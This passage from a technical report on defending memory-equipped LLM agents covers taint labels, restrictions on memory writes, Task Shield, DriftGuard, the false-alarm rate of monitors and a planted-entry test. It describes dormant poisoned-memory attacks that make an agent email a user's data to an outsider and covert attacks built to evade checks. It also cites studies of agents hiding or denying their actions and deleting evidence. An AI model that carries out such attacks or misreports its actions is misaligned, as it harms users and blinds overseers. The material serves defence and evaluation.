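Here $w(p,c)$ is a weight from 0 to 1 for how much parent $p$ influenced the entry, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the entry gets the highest risk level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold. The outsider's email E-77 has level 3, so entry M-418 gets level 3 too, and so does any summary that the agent later derives from M-418. When the agent tries to call a sensitive tool, the software checks the levels of the entries that led to the call and can block it.

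The simplest method gives every source in the input a weight of 1. This marks too many entries but does not depend on a model's judgement. If a second model estimates the weights instead, the mark can fade over repeated summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each step. By the fifth step it was $0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the mark was lost. The system also trusts an entry by default if no recorded parent exceeds the threshold. An operator can reverse this default, but the agent will then need a recorded trusted source or a fresh confirmation before it can act on a direct reminder from the user.

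In scripted tests, the full system blocked all three types of attack, while signatures alone blocked one. These tests fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so they check the system's logic but not how real models respond. In live tests on GPT-5.3-Codex, an unprotected agent took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials, and the protected agent never did. With so few trials, the true rate for the protected agent could be as high as 16%. The extra computing time was negligible, at about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved ones.

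### Four restrictions tested against one attack

Piet and colleagues tested four restrictions on memory against their dormant email attack. They used the automated search to tune the malicious emails against each restriction, so the results are more informative than those from a fixed set of attacks.

**Storing only user messages.** The software saves what the user typed and discards the agent's replies and tool results. This rule doesn't work for an explicit list, because the agent writes the items itself and may copy an attacker's text into one.

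**The software blocks memory writes after untrusted input.** Once the agent opens or searches the inbox, the software saves nothing more for the rest of the session, not even legitimate facts.

The software cuts memory entries to 80 characters or splits the conversation into smaller chunks, so that the trigger and the instruction are less likely to fit in the same entry or chunk. A full conversation history has no separate entries to cut.

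**Taint labels.** The software marks sessions and entries that untrusted text may have influenced, and blocks outgoing email in marked sessions.

The tables list results for Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second. For each model, they show attack success after 100 harmless sessions, then utility, which is the average success rate across seven kinds of harmless task. Each attack success figure is based on 20 cases.

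| Attack success | Explicit list | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Chunks found by meaning | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| User messages only | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| No writes after untrusted input | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 80 characters | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable |
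| Taint labels | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

| Utility | Explicit list | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Chunks found by meaning | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% / 62% | 94% / 80% | 99% / 99% | 86% / 84% |
| User messages only | Not applicable | 76% / 69% | 89% / 84% | 75% / 71% |
| No writes after untrusted input | 54% / 51% | 66% / 62% | 71% / 72% | 57% / 60% |
| 80 characters | 59% / 53% | 79% / 76% | 89% / 88% | Not applicable |
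| Taint labels | 51% / 40% | 65% / 54% | 71% / 71% | 57% / 58% |

Shortening memory entries to a length limit gave the least reliable protection. On Gemini 3.1 Pro with an explicit list, the attack worked as often as before, because a short instruction can fit within the limit.

The other restrictions reduced attack success to 10% or less. A 0% result means 0 cases out of 20, so the true rate could still be as high as about 16%. The remaining successes may not have come through memory, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked data in 1 case out of 20 even with no memory. This could happen if the agent opened the malicious email again during the later session.

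Storing only user messages can still let hostile text into memory, a weakness this experiment could not reveal. Software that treats everything in the user's message as trusted would save a prompt filled in by a link, like those Microsoft found, or a hostile email that a user pasted into the chat.

The averages hide which tasks stopped working. This table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro with memory in chunks.

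| Task | No defence | User messages only | No writes after untrusted input | 80 characters | Taint labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after very long intervening text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that read email | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
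| Reply to an email with text the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Send an email using notes from a session that read email | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using notes from earlier trusted sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The last figure for taint labels looks too good. Piet and colleagues describe this task as opening the inbox and then sending a reply, which they expected the rule to block. The test may have included cases that did not need both steps, or scored something other than sending. The average therefore probably understates how much taint labels interfere with tasks.

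### Why taint labels give a guarantee

The rule that Piet and colleagues tested has four parts:

1. Every session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the agent reads from an untrusted source or the software retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new entry takes the session's label at the moment the software saves it.
4. The software refuses every outgoing email while the session is tainted.

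The attack can't succeed, because the software allows the email only if the session is clean. The agent had opened the inbox before the software saved the poisoned entry, so the entry was tainted, and retrieving it tainted the later session too. This holds regardless of the model, the wording of the entry or how well the attacker has tuned it.

The rule works only if the software applies it completely. The operator must list every tool that can bring in outside text and every route by which data can leave. ChatGPT's macOS app leaked conversations by loading an image, and a rule that covered only email would not have stopped that. The memory software must also keep the labels when it merges or rewrites entries. Nobody knows the origin of entries saved before the operator turned the rule on, so the software should treat them as tainted.

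The rule counts the user's messages as trusted, so a prompt pre-filled by a link could enter memory labeled as clean. It also blocks only the sending of data, so a poisoned entry could still make the agent give bad advice or delete a file, unless the operator extends the block to other sensitive tools.

### The label rule in the example assistant

On 3 March, the assistant opens the outsider's email E-77, which taints session S-210. The memory software saves M-418 and labels it as tainted. On 14 April, a user asks about tax, and the software retrieves M-102, M-377 and M-418. M-418 taints the session. The model still follows the poisoned entry and tries to email the user's message to the outsider, but the software blocks the email. The assistant receives an error and can still answer the tax question.

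The next day, the user's real accountant emails to ask for last year's pension total. The user has the assistant open the email and tells it to reply with the figure. Opening the email tainted the session, so the software blocks this reply too, although the user chose both the recipient and the text. The user has to send it by hand. The same thing would happen with any harmless email that the user asks the assistant to open and answer.

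Over time, the rule can also block email in sessions that never open the inbox. If 10% of entries are tainted and the software retrieves eight for each request, the chance of retrieving at least one tainted entry is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, assuming tainted entries come up no more often than others. Every entry the software saves in the session after that is also tainted, so the tainted share grows. An explicit list is the extreme case, because one tainted item blocks all email until someone removes it.

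An operator can soften the rule by having the assistant ask the user instead of refusing. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes PerMIT, a system in which an approval covers one exact value for one tool. The assistant would show the accountant's address and the pension figure, and the user's approval would not extend to any other address. The theft would also trigger a question about an unfamiliar recipient. This protection is weaker than a block because a user who sees many such questions may approve one without reading it.

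Ouyang and Hou propose a finer rule that checks the source of each important part of a tool call. A recipient may come from the user's request or a trusted contact list, but not from an outside email. The accountant's reply could go through even with tainted text in the input, while the outsider's address would fail the check. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked the whole session allowed none of the legitimate actions. The finer rule allowed 9 and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. But it needs reliable sources for legitimate values, and the tests supplied those sources in advance. An operator would have to connect the contact list, invoices or other records and decide which to trust.

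### Choosing by what the agent does

The right restriction depends on which tasks users need most. Piet and colleagues define three patterns of use and give each kind of task a weight. Applying their weights to the task scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro with memory in chunks gives these averages:

| Restriction | Mostly recalling information | Balanced use | Mostly handling email | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
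| No defence | 99% | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| User messages only | 87% | 94% | 90% | 5% |
| No writes after untrusted input | 91% | 82% | 72% | 5% |
| 80 characters | 94% | 92% | 90% | 30% |
| Taint labels | 90% | 84% | 72% | 0% |

The weights are plausible guesses, because there is no public data on how people divide their time with such assistants. An operator with usage records would do better to calculate weights from those records. If taint labels also block replies that use older notes, as Piet and colleagues expected, the labels' scores fall to 84%, 70% and 59%.

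For an agent that mostly recalls information and seldom sends anything, taint labels are the best choice. They lower performance by one to seven points more than a ban on writes after untrusted input, but the protection no longer depends on how the model behaves. If the agent never needs to send anything, the operator can simply remove the tools that send data out.

A strict block would disable too much of an assistant that answers email all day. Storing only user messages lets it do most of its work, if users don't need it to remember its own suggestions. The operator should also exclude prompts filled in by links, and require approval of the exact recipient when untrusted text is in the model's input. This combination has no formal guarantee, so it also needs a check on outgoing actions.

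When memory is an explicit list, the software can't store only user messages, but it can refuse to add items after the agent has read outside text, or show the user each proposed item with its source. Users can judge a short item more easily than a long summary, although they may still approve a plausible falsehood.

An agent that works overnight has nobody to approve its actions, but it can queue emails from tainted sessions for approval in the morning. If several users share a memory, the software also needs to check an entry's source when the entry moves from one user's private notes to the shared store, because an entry that could have harmed only one user can then reach all of them.

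## Detecting the side action when it happens

A poisoned entry that gets past the checks on memory does no harm until the agent acts on it. The agent then makes a tool call with a recipient and a text, which is easier to judge than a plausible note in memory. Software can compare that call with what the user asked for, with what the final response tells the user, and with what the agent would have done without the retrieved entry. In the invented tax theft, all three comparisons expose the email. The user asked a question and didn't request an email, the answer doesn't mention one, and the assistant would not have sent one without entry M-418. But many harmless sessions fail the same comparisons, which makes detection hard.

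### The action and the user's request

Prompt injection filters usually try to decide whether a text is harmful. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead checks whether each action serves the user's goals. An attacker can word an instruction innocently, but it will still have little to do with the user's request.

Task Shield runs a language model alongside the agent. Whenever the user writes something, this model extracts the instructions and adds them to a list of the user's tasks, $T_u$. When the agent proposes a tool call $e$, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much the call contributes to each task $t$ on the list, and the software adds up the scores:

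$$C(e)=\sum_{t\in T_u} c(e,t)$$

If the total is zero, the software blocks the call and sends the agent a message listing the action that failed the check and the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. The scores are graded because a useful step often doesn't appear in the request. For example, looking up free rooms gets a high score when the user wants to book a meeting room. Task Shield also checks tool results and attaches a warning to any that contain unrelated instructions.

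Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on GPT-4o with AgentDojo, the benchmark that pairs ordinary requests with injected ones. Against the strongest of three attacks, Task Shield reduced attack success from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack, 69.79% instead of 50.08%. Without an attack, it completed 73.20% with Task Shield and 69.07% without. Each task ran only once, so the last difference may be chance, but there is no sign that Task Shield reduced ordinary task completion. By contrast, a filter that classified tool results as hostile or harmless cut ordinary task completion to 41.24%.

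Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the check relies on a language model's judgement, so it may work less well with a weaker model, and an attacker can try to fool it. Lee and colleagues later ran Task Shield on four other models and recorded how many of the attacks that still succeeded were covert. The table gives their results for the same attack, which poses as an important message from the user.

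| Model | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with Task Shield | Covert share without a defence | Covert share with Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.62% | 11.06% | 79% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 12.33% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 2.21% | 50% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.02% | 0.11% | 54% | 100% (one run) |

Task Shield reduced covert successes on Qwen3-235B from 282 to 96 in 949 runs. But of the 105 attacks that still succeeded, only 9 were visible in the final response. An operator who installs such a check will therefore have fewer thefts, but users will notice a smaller share of them, so their complaints will be an even poorer measure of how many attacks succeed.

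Neither study explains why the covert share rose. The calls that pass the check may be those that most resemble part of the user's task, so the agent has less reason to mention them separately. The agent may also be removing its own disclosures in response to the check. Task Shield, as Jia and colleagues designed it, checks the text of the agent's messages as well as its tool calls, so it may flag a sentence saying that the agent sent an extra email. An operator can avoid this risk by checking only the tool calls.

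The check also did worse against an attack that Lee and colleagues built to stay covert. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with Task Shield, the attack still succeeded in 20.23% of runs, and 89% of those successes were covert.

These were single sessions without memory. With memory, the result depends heavily on what the checking model accepts as the user's wishes. The invented tax entry is disguised as a user preference, so if the software shows it to the checking model as something the user wants, the email to the outsider will score highly and pass. The list of tasks should therefore come only from what the user typed in the current session, or from the standing task if the session runs on a schedule. A real preference, such as sending the accountant a copy of every tax question, will then also fail the check. The software can make an exception for a preference that it can trace to a message the user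 wrote.

Broad requests also weaken the check. Jia and colleagues point out that if a user tells the agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the list defines the tasks. Anyone who can add to the list can then insert an action that appears to serve the user's request.

### The action and the final response

To find covert side actions, software can list every effect the agent had outside the conversation and check whether the user asked for each one or was told about it. An effect that fails both tests should raise an alarm.

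An agent's honest reports leave out about nine in ten of its actions, so the list must be selective. It can omit searches and opened files but should include sent emails, payments, shared documents, calendar invitations, changed passwords and deleted records. It must also include any request that sends data to an outside address, even through a tool meant only for reading. Unit 42's travel assistant, for example, leaked the booking details through its web-reading tool.

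Some tools come with labels that help detect side actions. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these labels as advisory. A careless or hostile provider can label a tool wrongly, so an operator should label the agent's tools independently.

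Reversible actions belong on the list too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had received incomplete tool results. Of the 12 agents that went ahead with a reversible action, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs where they acted.

The software that runs the tools should produce the list, because agents often fail to report what they know. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, cites a test by Huang and colleagues in which a tool accepted a query but never returned the results. None of 200 reports by GPT-5.5 mentioned the missing data, and an instruction to be honest made no difference. Yet the model identified the gap every time Huang and colleagues asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing. Rocchia then added a structured record with a section for unresolved items,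 but it mirrored the prose report.

An agent's report can also be false. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied coding agents that could run a planted file because it had the same name as a module they needed. In most trials where the planted code ran, the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. In three of the 13 reports that did, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times, the last in a trial with GLM-5.3.

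Telling the agent to be more careful may make things worse. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a reminder to check the report against the actions the agent had executed led to more lies. Agents also claim things that never happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared on the page, then added events to a real calendar based on booking details it had never seen. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either, because an agent's understanding or intent does not establish what it sent.

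The list should come from a record of events rather than a comparison of files before and after the session. In the module-shadowing trials, some agents deleted or overwrote the file that marked an execution, so the final workspace no longer showed that the execution had happened. An email assistant could likewise remove evidence of a sent message by deleting it from the sent folder.

The simplest way to use the list is to show it to the user below the answer. After the tax question, the user would see a correct explanation of pension relief, then a line saying that the assistant had sent one email and giving the recipient's address. The user knows what they asked for, so no model has to judge whether the email was legitimate. The list therefore complements Task Shield. In the Qwen3-235B test, it would have shown users the 96 attacks that Task Shield missed and the responses did not reveal,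 although some users would not have read it.

By then the email has been sent. To prevent the theft, the software can hold outgoing messages until the final response is ready and release them only if they pass the check. In the tax session, the answer came four seconds after the email, so nobody would notice the delay. Holding an action doesn't work when the agent needs its result to continue, as with a payment that must go through before the agent can book a hotel. The software has to check such actions against the user's request before carrying them out.

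### The action with and without the memory entry

Neither of these comparisons can identify the memory entry behind a side action. The direct way to find it is to rerun the session without a given entry and see whether the agent still acts the same way. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why reading the entries may not be enough, using the example of a flight-booking agent that retrieves five of them. One looks suspicious by the usual measures but is harmless. Another reads like a routine note but supplies the attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. Only changing that note prevents the leak.

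To measure each entry's effect, Pan and colleagues replay recorded sessions in a test environment:

1. The software restores the state of the session just before the agent chose an action.
2. A language model rewrites one retrieved entry, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts.
3. The agent finishes the task twice, once with the original entry and once with the rewritten one, under otherwise matching conditions.
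4. The software records whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a breach of policy, or let a failed task succeed.

The method repeats this three times for each retrieved entry and keeps the majority result for each of the four outcomes. With four entries, one decision requires 12 altered continuations. Each may involve many model and tool calls, so the method is too slow to run while a user is waiting.

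DriftGuard therefore does the replays in advance and uses the results to train a smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict them. Before each action, this model reads the user's request, the session so far and the retrieved entries, and estimates the probability of each of the four outcomes for every entry. The entry's risk is the highest of the four:

$$s=\max(\hat y_{\text{action}},\ \hat y_{\text{attack}},\ \hat y_{\text{violation}},\ \hat y_{\text{task}})$$

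If the risk reaches a set threshold, another model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests) rewrites the entry before the agent reads it. DriftGuard therefore predicts a side action from the entry and the situation instead of observing one.

Pan and colleagues tried this against three attacks on three benchmarks. The table shows attack success without a defence and with DriftGuard.

| What the poisoned entries do | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench |
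|---|---|---|---|
| Openly redirect the agent | 46.68% → 5.28% | 21.51% → 5.27% | 26.13% → 6.01% |
| Give false records of past success | 48.32% → 4.17% | 22.64% → 5.95% | 19.72% → 4.82% |
| Wait for a trigger | 77.41% → 3.25% | 23.37% → 6.23% | 35.84% → 5.46% |

In the same tests, attacks still succeeded 7% to 14% of the time against A-MemGuard, the defence that compares entries with each other. DriftGuard was also faster, adding 1.52 seconds per task, while A-MemGuard added 6.19. Direct replay took about half a minute, roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. Most of DriftGuard's delay came from rewriting the flagged entries, not from scoring them.

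When Pan and colleagues withheld the session so far from the risk model, its average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector ranks harmful entries above harmless ones) fell from 0.61 to 0.47 on AgentPoison data. This is consistent with the weakness of filters that check only an entry's text.

These results may not carry over to an operator's own agent. Pan and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, using sessions held out from it. An operator would first have to produce similar sessions, with known attacks, on their own agent. Pan and colleagues also caution that rewriting entries may not remain safe with unfamiliar attacks or in new fields.

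DriftGuard changes only one entry at a time, so its replays can miss a threat that is stored twice. Suppose the assistant has copied the tax instruction from M-418 into a second entry, and the software retrieves both. Neutralising either one doesn't stop the email, because the other still triggers it, so both entries look harmless. An additional replay with no memory would show that memory caused the email, but not which entries were involved.

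A changed action also doesn't prove that an entry is hostile, because memory is supposed to change what an agent does. If a user asks the assistant to send last year's pension total to the accountant, and the accountant's address is stored only in memory, removing that entry will stop a legitimate email. To avoid this mistake, DriftGuard removes only the suspicious part of an entry, but it relies on a language model to decide which part that is.

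### How many alarms are real

The same problem undermines a simpler use of memory records, raising an alarm whenever the agent reads its memory and then sends an email. Leong measured how often this happens without an attack, in 4,160 sessions across 13 models. The agents had stored facts such as meeting times and deadlines, and their task was to send the team a status update. They read their memory and then sent an email in 24.7% of sessions when checking memory was optional and in 57.6% when it was mandatory.

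How often the pattern appears in harmless sessions depends heavily on the model and the design of its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed it in 76% to 100% of these sessions. GPT-4.1 never showed it when it had to look up facts by exact name, but did in 33 of 40 sessions when it could search by meaning. If the software itself retrieves entries for every message, as in the invented assistant, almost every email follows a retrieval. The pattern then doesn't help tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, even though the log records the retrievals.

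Another rule is to flag any email that leaves the organisation. Leong gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro legitimate tasks that required writing to a client, a supplier or an auditor, and the rule flagged all 129 emails they sent. Leong points out that this was certain to happen because every task required an outside recipient, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would flag legitimate emails in an ordinary office. A rule that required both a read before the send and an outside recipient still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

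A rate like 25% may sound tolerable until one counts the alarms. The useful measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that contain an attack, $r$ the detector's recall (the share of attacks it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags). Real alarms make up a share $r\pi$ of all sessions and false alarms a share $f(1-\pi)$, so

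$$\text{PPV}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The example assistant handles 10,000 sessions a month, and 5 of them include a theft, so $\pi$ is 0.0005. Leong's detector had a recall of about 98%. If it kept that recall and flagged 25% of all harmless sessions, it would raise about 5 true alarms and 2,500 false ones a month, so only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 208 hours a month, more than a full-time job.

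The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate, if recall stays at 98%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,499 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50% |

Half the alarms will be real only if the false-positive rate is about as low as the attack rate, which here is 1 in 2,000. Few detectors have a false-positive rate that low, and improving recall from 98% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

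The 25% assumption is probably too pessimistic for this assistant, because only sessions that send email can show the pattern. If a quarter of sessions send email and the rate applies only to those, false alarms fall to about 625 a month. Even then, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

The same arithmetic applies to DriftGuard, which judges entries rather than sessions. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna on MPBench, about 4% of retrieved entries had a harmful effect. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless entries, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones. At those rates, about 19% of the flagged entries would be harmful. A false alarm from DriftGuard is much less of a problem, though, because it leads to an automatic rewrite rather than a review by a person. But when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the software rewrote nearly every entry, the agent's success at ordinary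 tasks collapsed.

### Combining checks

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two checks to agree. Suppose a second check flags emails to any address that appears in neither the user's request nor the contact list. Suppose also that it catches 90% of the thefts and flags 2% of harmless sessions. These two figures are invented. If the errors of the two checks are independent, both among thefts and among harmless sessions, the rates multiply:

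$$r=0.98\times0.90=0.88 \qquad f=0.25\times0.02=0.005$$

The assistant would then raise about 4 true alarms and 50 false ones a month. Recall would be lower, but the operator would have 54 alarms to review instead of 2,500. That is few enough to replay the flagged sessions directly, provided that the replay uses simulated tools and cannot send the email again.

The figure of 50 false alarms a month depends on the assumption that the two checks are independent, which will often be wrong. If the first check also flags every harmless session that the second one flags, there will be 200 false alarms a month. Leong's combined rule is an extreme case because the check for outside recipients flagged every legitimate email in that test, so it could not clear any of the sessions that the read-then-send pattern had flagged.

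Comparing an action with the user's request and with a replay can also produce the same false alarm twice. Suppose the user wants the accountant to get a copy of every tax question, and a memory entry records that preference. Each copy looks unrequested, and it disappears in a replay without the entry. Both checks will flag the same harmless email every time, so their agreement isn't further evidence of a backdoor. Checking where the entry came from would help more than running the second check.

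Attackers can also make the errors dependent. If a theft looks like part of the user's task, it may pass the check against the request, and the agent may also leave it out of the final response. Most of the surviving attacks in Lee and colleagues' Task Shield test were left out in this way. An operator should therefore estimate the combined rates from real harmless sessions and planted attacks rather than by multiplying figures from separate studies.

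### Asking the user about risky actions

False alarms are also less disruptive if the software asks the user about the action, since the user can answer in seconds. Users wouldn't tolerate a question before every tool call, so the software should ask only when an action is hard to undo or sends data to someone new. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a related system, POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Sending an email is hard to reverse, but saving a draft usually isn't.

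Suppose the example assistant sends email in 2,500 sessions a month, and in 250 of them the recipient is legitimate but appears in neither the request nor the contact list. Adding the 5 thefts makes 255 questions a month, or about one for every 39 sessions overall. Only 2% of the questions would concern a theft. That would be a poor rate for alarms sent to a security team, but each question goes to the person who knows the answer and delays a legitimate email by only a few seconds.

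If users refused four of the five malicious emails, one theft a month would still succeed. How many they refuse will depend partly on what the approval request shows. Users are likely to approve "Allow the assistant to send an email?" without thinking. A better request would show the email's full address and text, and that the address came from a message received on 3 March, not from anything the user wrote.

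## Testing whether the monitoring works

To find out how many thefts the logs, memory checks and approval requests would catch, an operator can attack a copy of the agent with a poisoned memory entry whose side action is harmless. Published error rates were measured on other agents, and the operator can't measure the rate in live use because covert thefts that the monitoring misses go uncounted.

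### The planted-entry test

For the invented email assistant, the test has eight steps:

1. The operator makes an isolated copy of the assistant, with the same model version, system prompt, tools, memory software and monitoring, and a copy of the live memory. Simulated tools replace every tool that can reach the outside world. They record each call and return a normal result, but send nothing.
2. The operator chooses a harmless marker to stand in for the theft, such as an email to an address on a domain the operator owns. Each trial uses a different address, and the monitoring must treat it like any other unfamiliar one.
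3. The operator puts a message in the simulated mailbox that tries to make the assistant save an entry about tax, then asks the assistant to summarise the day's email.
4. The copy handles unrelated sessions, perhaps 100, and saves new entries as usual.
5. A simulated user asks about tax.
6. The operator records how far the attack got, and which monitor raised an alarm at which point.
7. The operator restores the copy to its starting state and repeats the sequence with a harmless message in place of the hostile one.
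8. The operator deletes the copy, so that no planted entry can reach the live memory.

During the test, the monitors should record alarms without blocking anything. Otherwise a memory check that stops most attacks would leave the check on outgoing email almost untested. A few final runs with blocking switched on can show whether an alarm stops the email.

The simulated tools need to give realistic replies. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), which studies whether models act on hostile instructions they have stored, describes a tool that reported the task complete. The model then stopped before the side action, which looked just like safe behaviour.

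Each trial needs a separate result for five stages:

| Stage | What counts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Memory contains an entry with the attacker's meaning | The memory itself |
| Retrieved | That entry, or one derived from it, is in the model's input during the tax session | The full model input |
| Acted on | The assistant requests an email to the marker address | The tool-call log |
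| Undisclosed | The final response does not reveal the email | The final response |
| Detected | A monitor raises an alarm at any point | The alarm log, with times |

A call to the save tool does not prove that the agent stored the attack. In Leong's tests of October 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called it in 24 of 30 runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the address in 7 of 30 runs, each time inside a security warning. Searching memory for the exact hostile text misses stored attacks, because memory software rewrites entries. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model judge whether memory contained an exact copy of the text, a rewritten version, fragments or none of it.

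A tester who checks only the search results can also miss an attack. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with Memora, the search returned 12 facts, none of them hostile. The software then added seven session records linked to those facts, and one of the records contained the attack. The tester therefore needs the model's full input, which Leong showed is missing from the tool-call log when retrieval is implicit.

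An attack can succeed without the memory tool. When Leong removed the tool for reading stored facts, three models searched the document collection again, found the attacker's original document and sent the email anyway. This happened in 13 of 40 runs with GLM-5, 22 with gpt-oss-120b and 39 with Mistral Large 3. The test copy should keep the hostile message in the mailbox, where a real one would stay, and the tester should record how the instruction reached the input.

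*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of defences in harmless use, groups defences by whether they act when the agent stores an entry, when the software retrieves it, or just before it affects a decision. An operator can sort alarms the same way, but should also record whether each monitor received the hostile text. In Leong's tests of nine open models, two filters changed nothing in 360 runs each because they read only the user's messages and the attack arrived in a document. A third filter examined that document every time but was too weak and let it through. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as judges, each flagged the same document 50 times out of 50.

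### Matched runs without the entry

The matched run in step 7 shows whether an alarm comes from the poisoned entry or from something both runs share. Suppose the monitoring raises an alarm in 57 of 60 planted runs. If it also raises one in 40 of the 60 matched runs, it is mostly reacting to something both runs share, such as the subject of tax.

A harder comparison uses a legitimate entry of the same kind, in which the user has asked the assistant to copy tax questions to an accountant. Leong's runs without an attack included no such case. They produced no false alarms in 2,520 attempts, but they contained neither an attacker's address nor a sensitive document, so Leong does not treat the result as a false-positive rate for legitimate email that looks suspicious.

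Planted and matched runs should behave alike until the entry can have an effect. Leong applied a similar rule to defences and rejected one apparent success, a fall in attacks from 100% to 0%, because the two groups of runs differed before the defence took effect. Alternating the two kinds of run on the same day also helps, since a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

Sixty matched runs are too few to estimate how many false alarms the monitoring will raise in live use. Even if none raises an alarm, the true rate could be about 5%, or 500 false alarms a month for the example assistant. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. These are easiest to collect from live traffic. The operator can run the new monitoring for a few weeks without letting it block anything, keep the existing protections on, and review every alarm.

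### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose the operator makes 1,000 attempts to plant the tax entry. The assistant stores it in 60% of them. In the next tax session, the software retrieves half of the stored entries, and the assistant acts on 40% of those. Because each rate applies only to the attacks that passed the previous stage, the rates multiply:

$$P(\text{acted on}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

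The table adds two more invented rates, for side actions that the final response leaves out and for those that no monitor catches.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Out of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 60% | 600 |
| Retrieved | 50% | 300 |
| Acted on | 40% | 120 |
| Undisclosed | 70% | 84 |
| Missed by the monitoring | 20% | 17 |

A final rate of 1.7% understates the risk, because 600 attempts have left a poisoned entry in memory and every later tax question gives each entry another chance to cause a theft. A stored entry has a 20% chance of causing a theft in any one tax session, and a 67% chance of causing at least one in a month with five independent tax sessions. About 40% of all attempts would therefore lead to a theft within a month, and nearly 60% within a year.

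A different assistant could reach the same 12% by storing only 12% of the attempts and acting on every entry it stored. Its rate would stay at 12% however long the entries remained. The final rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two assistants, but the first assistant's operator should restrict what it saves, while the second's should concentrate on outgoing actions.

### What published benchmarks can show about monitoring

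*Hidden in Memory*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measures the first three stages separately. The researchers combined documents from 15 sources with false memories to make 700 attacks, 200 of which aimed at a later action by the agent. To test the later stages, they put entries into memory and started new sessions, half of which opened with a request related to the entry. The table shows the results for attacks aimed at actions when the request was related and the agents saved their own memories. The last column is the product of the other three.

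| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Sonnet 4.6's apparent safety in the last column comes almost entirely from refusing to store the poisoned entry. Once a poisoned entry was in its input, it acted on the entry 60% of the time. An operator who switched to Sonnet 4.6 but kept a memory built by another model would lose most of that protection. A test that only followed complete attacks would have missed this, because too few entries would have reached the later stages.

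The products are rough because the early and late stages used different samples. For complete attacks of this kind, the researchers report success rates from 3% to 66%. When the request was unrelated to the entry, the rates were 5% or lower.

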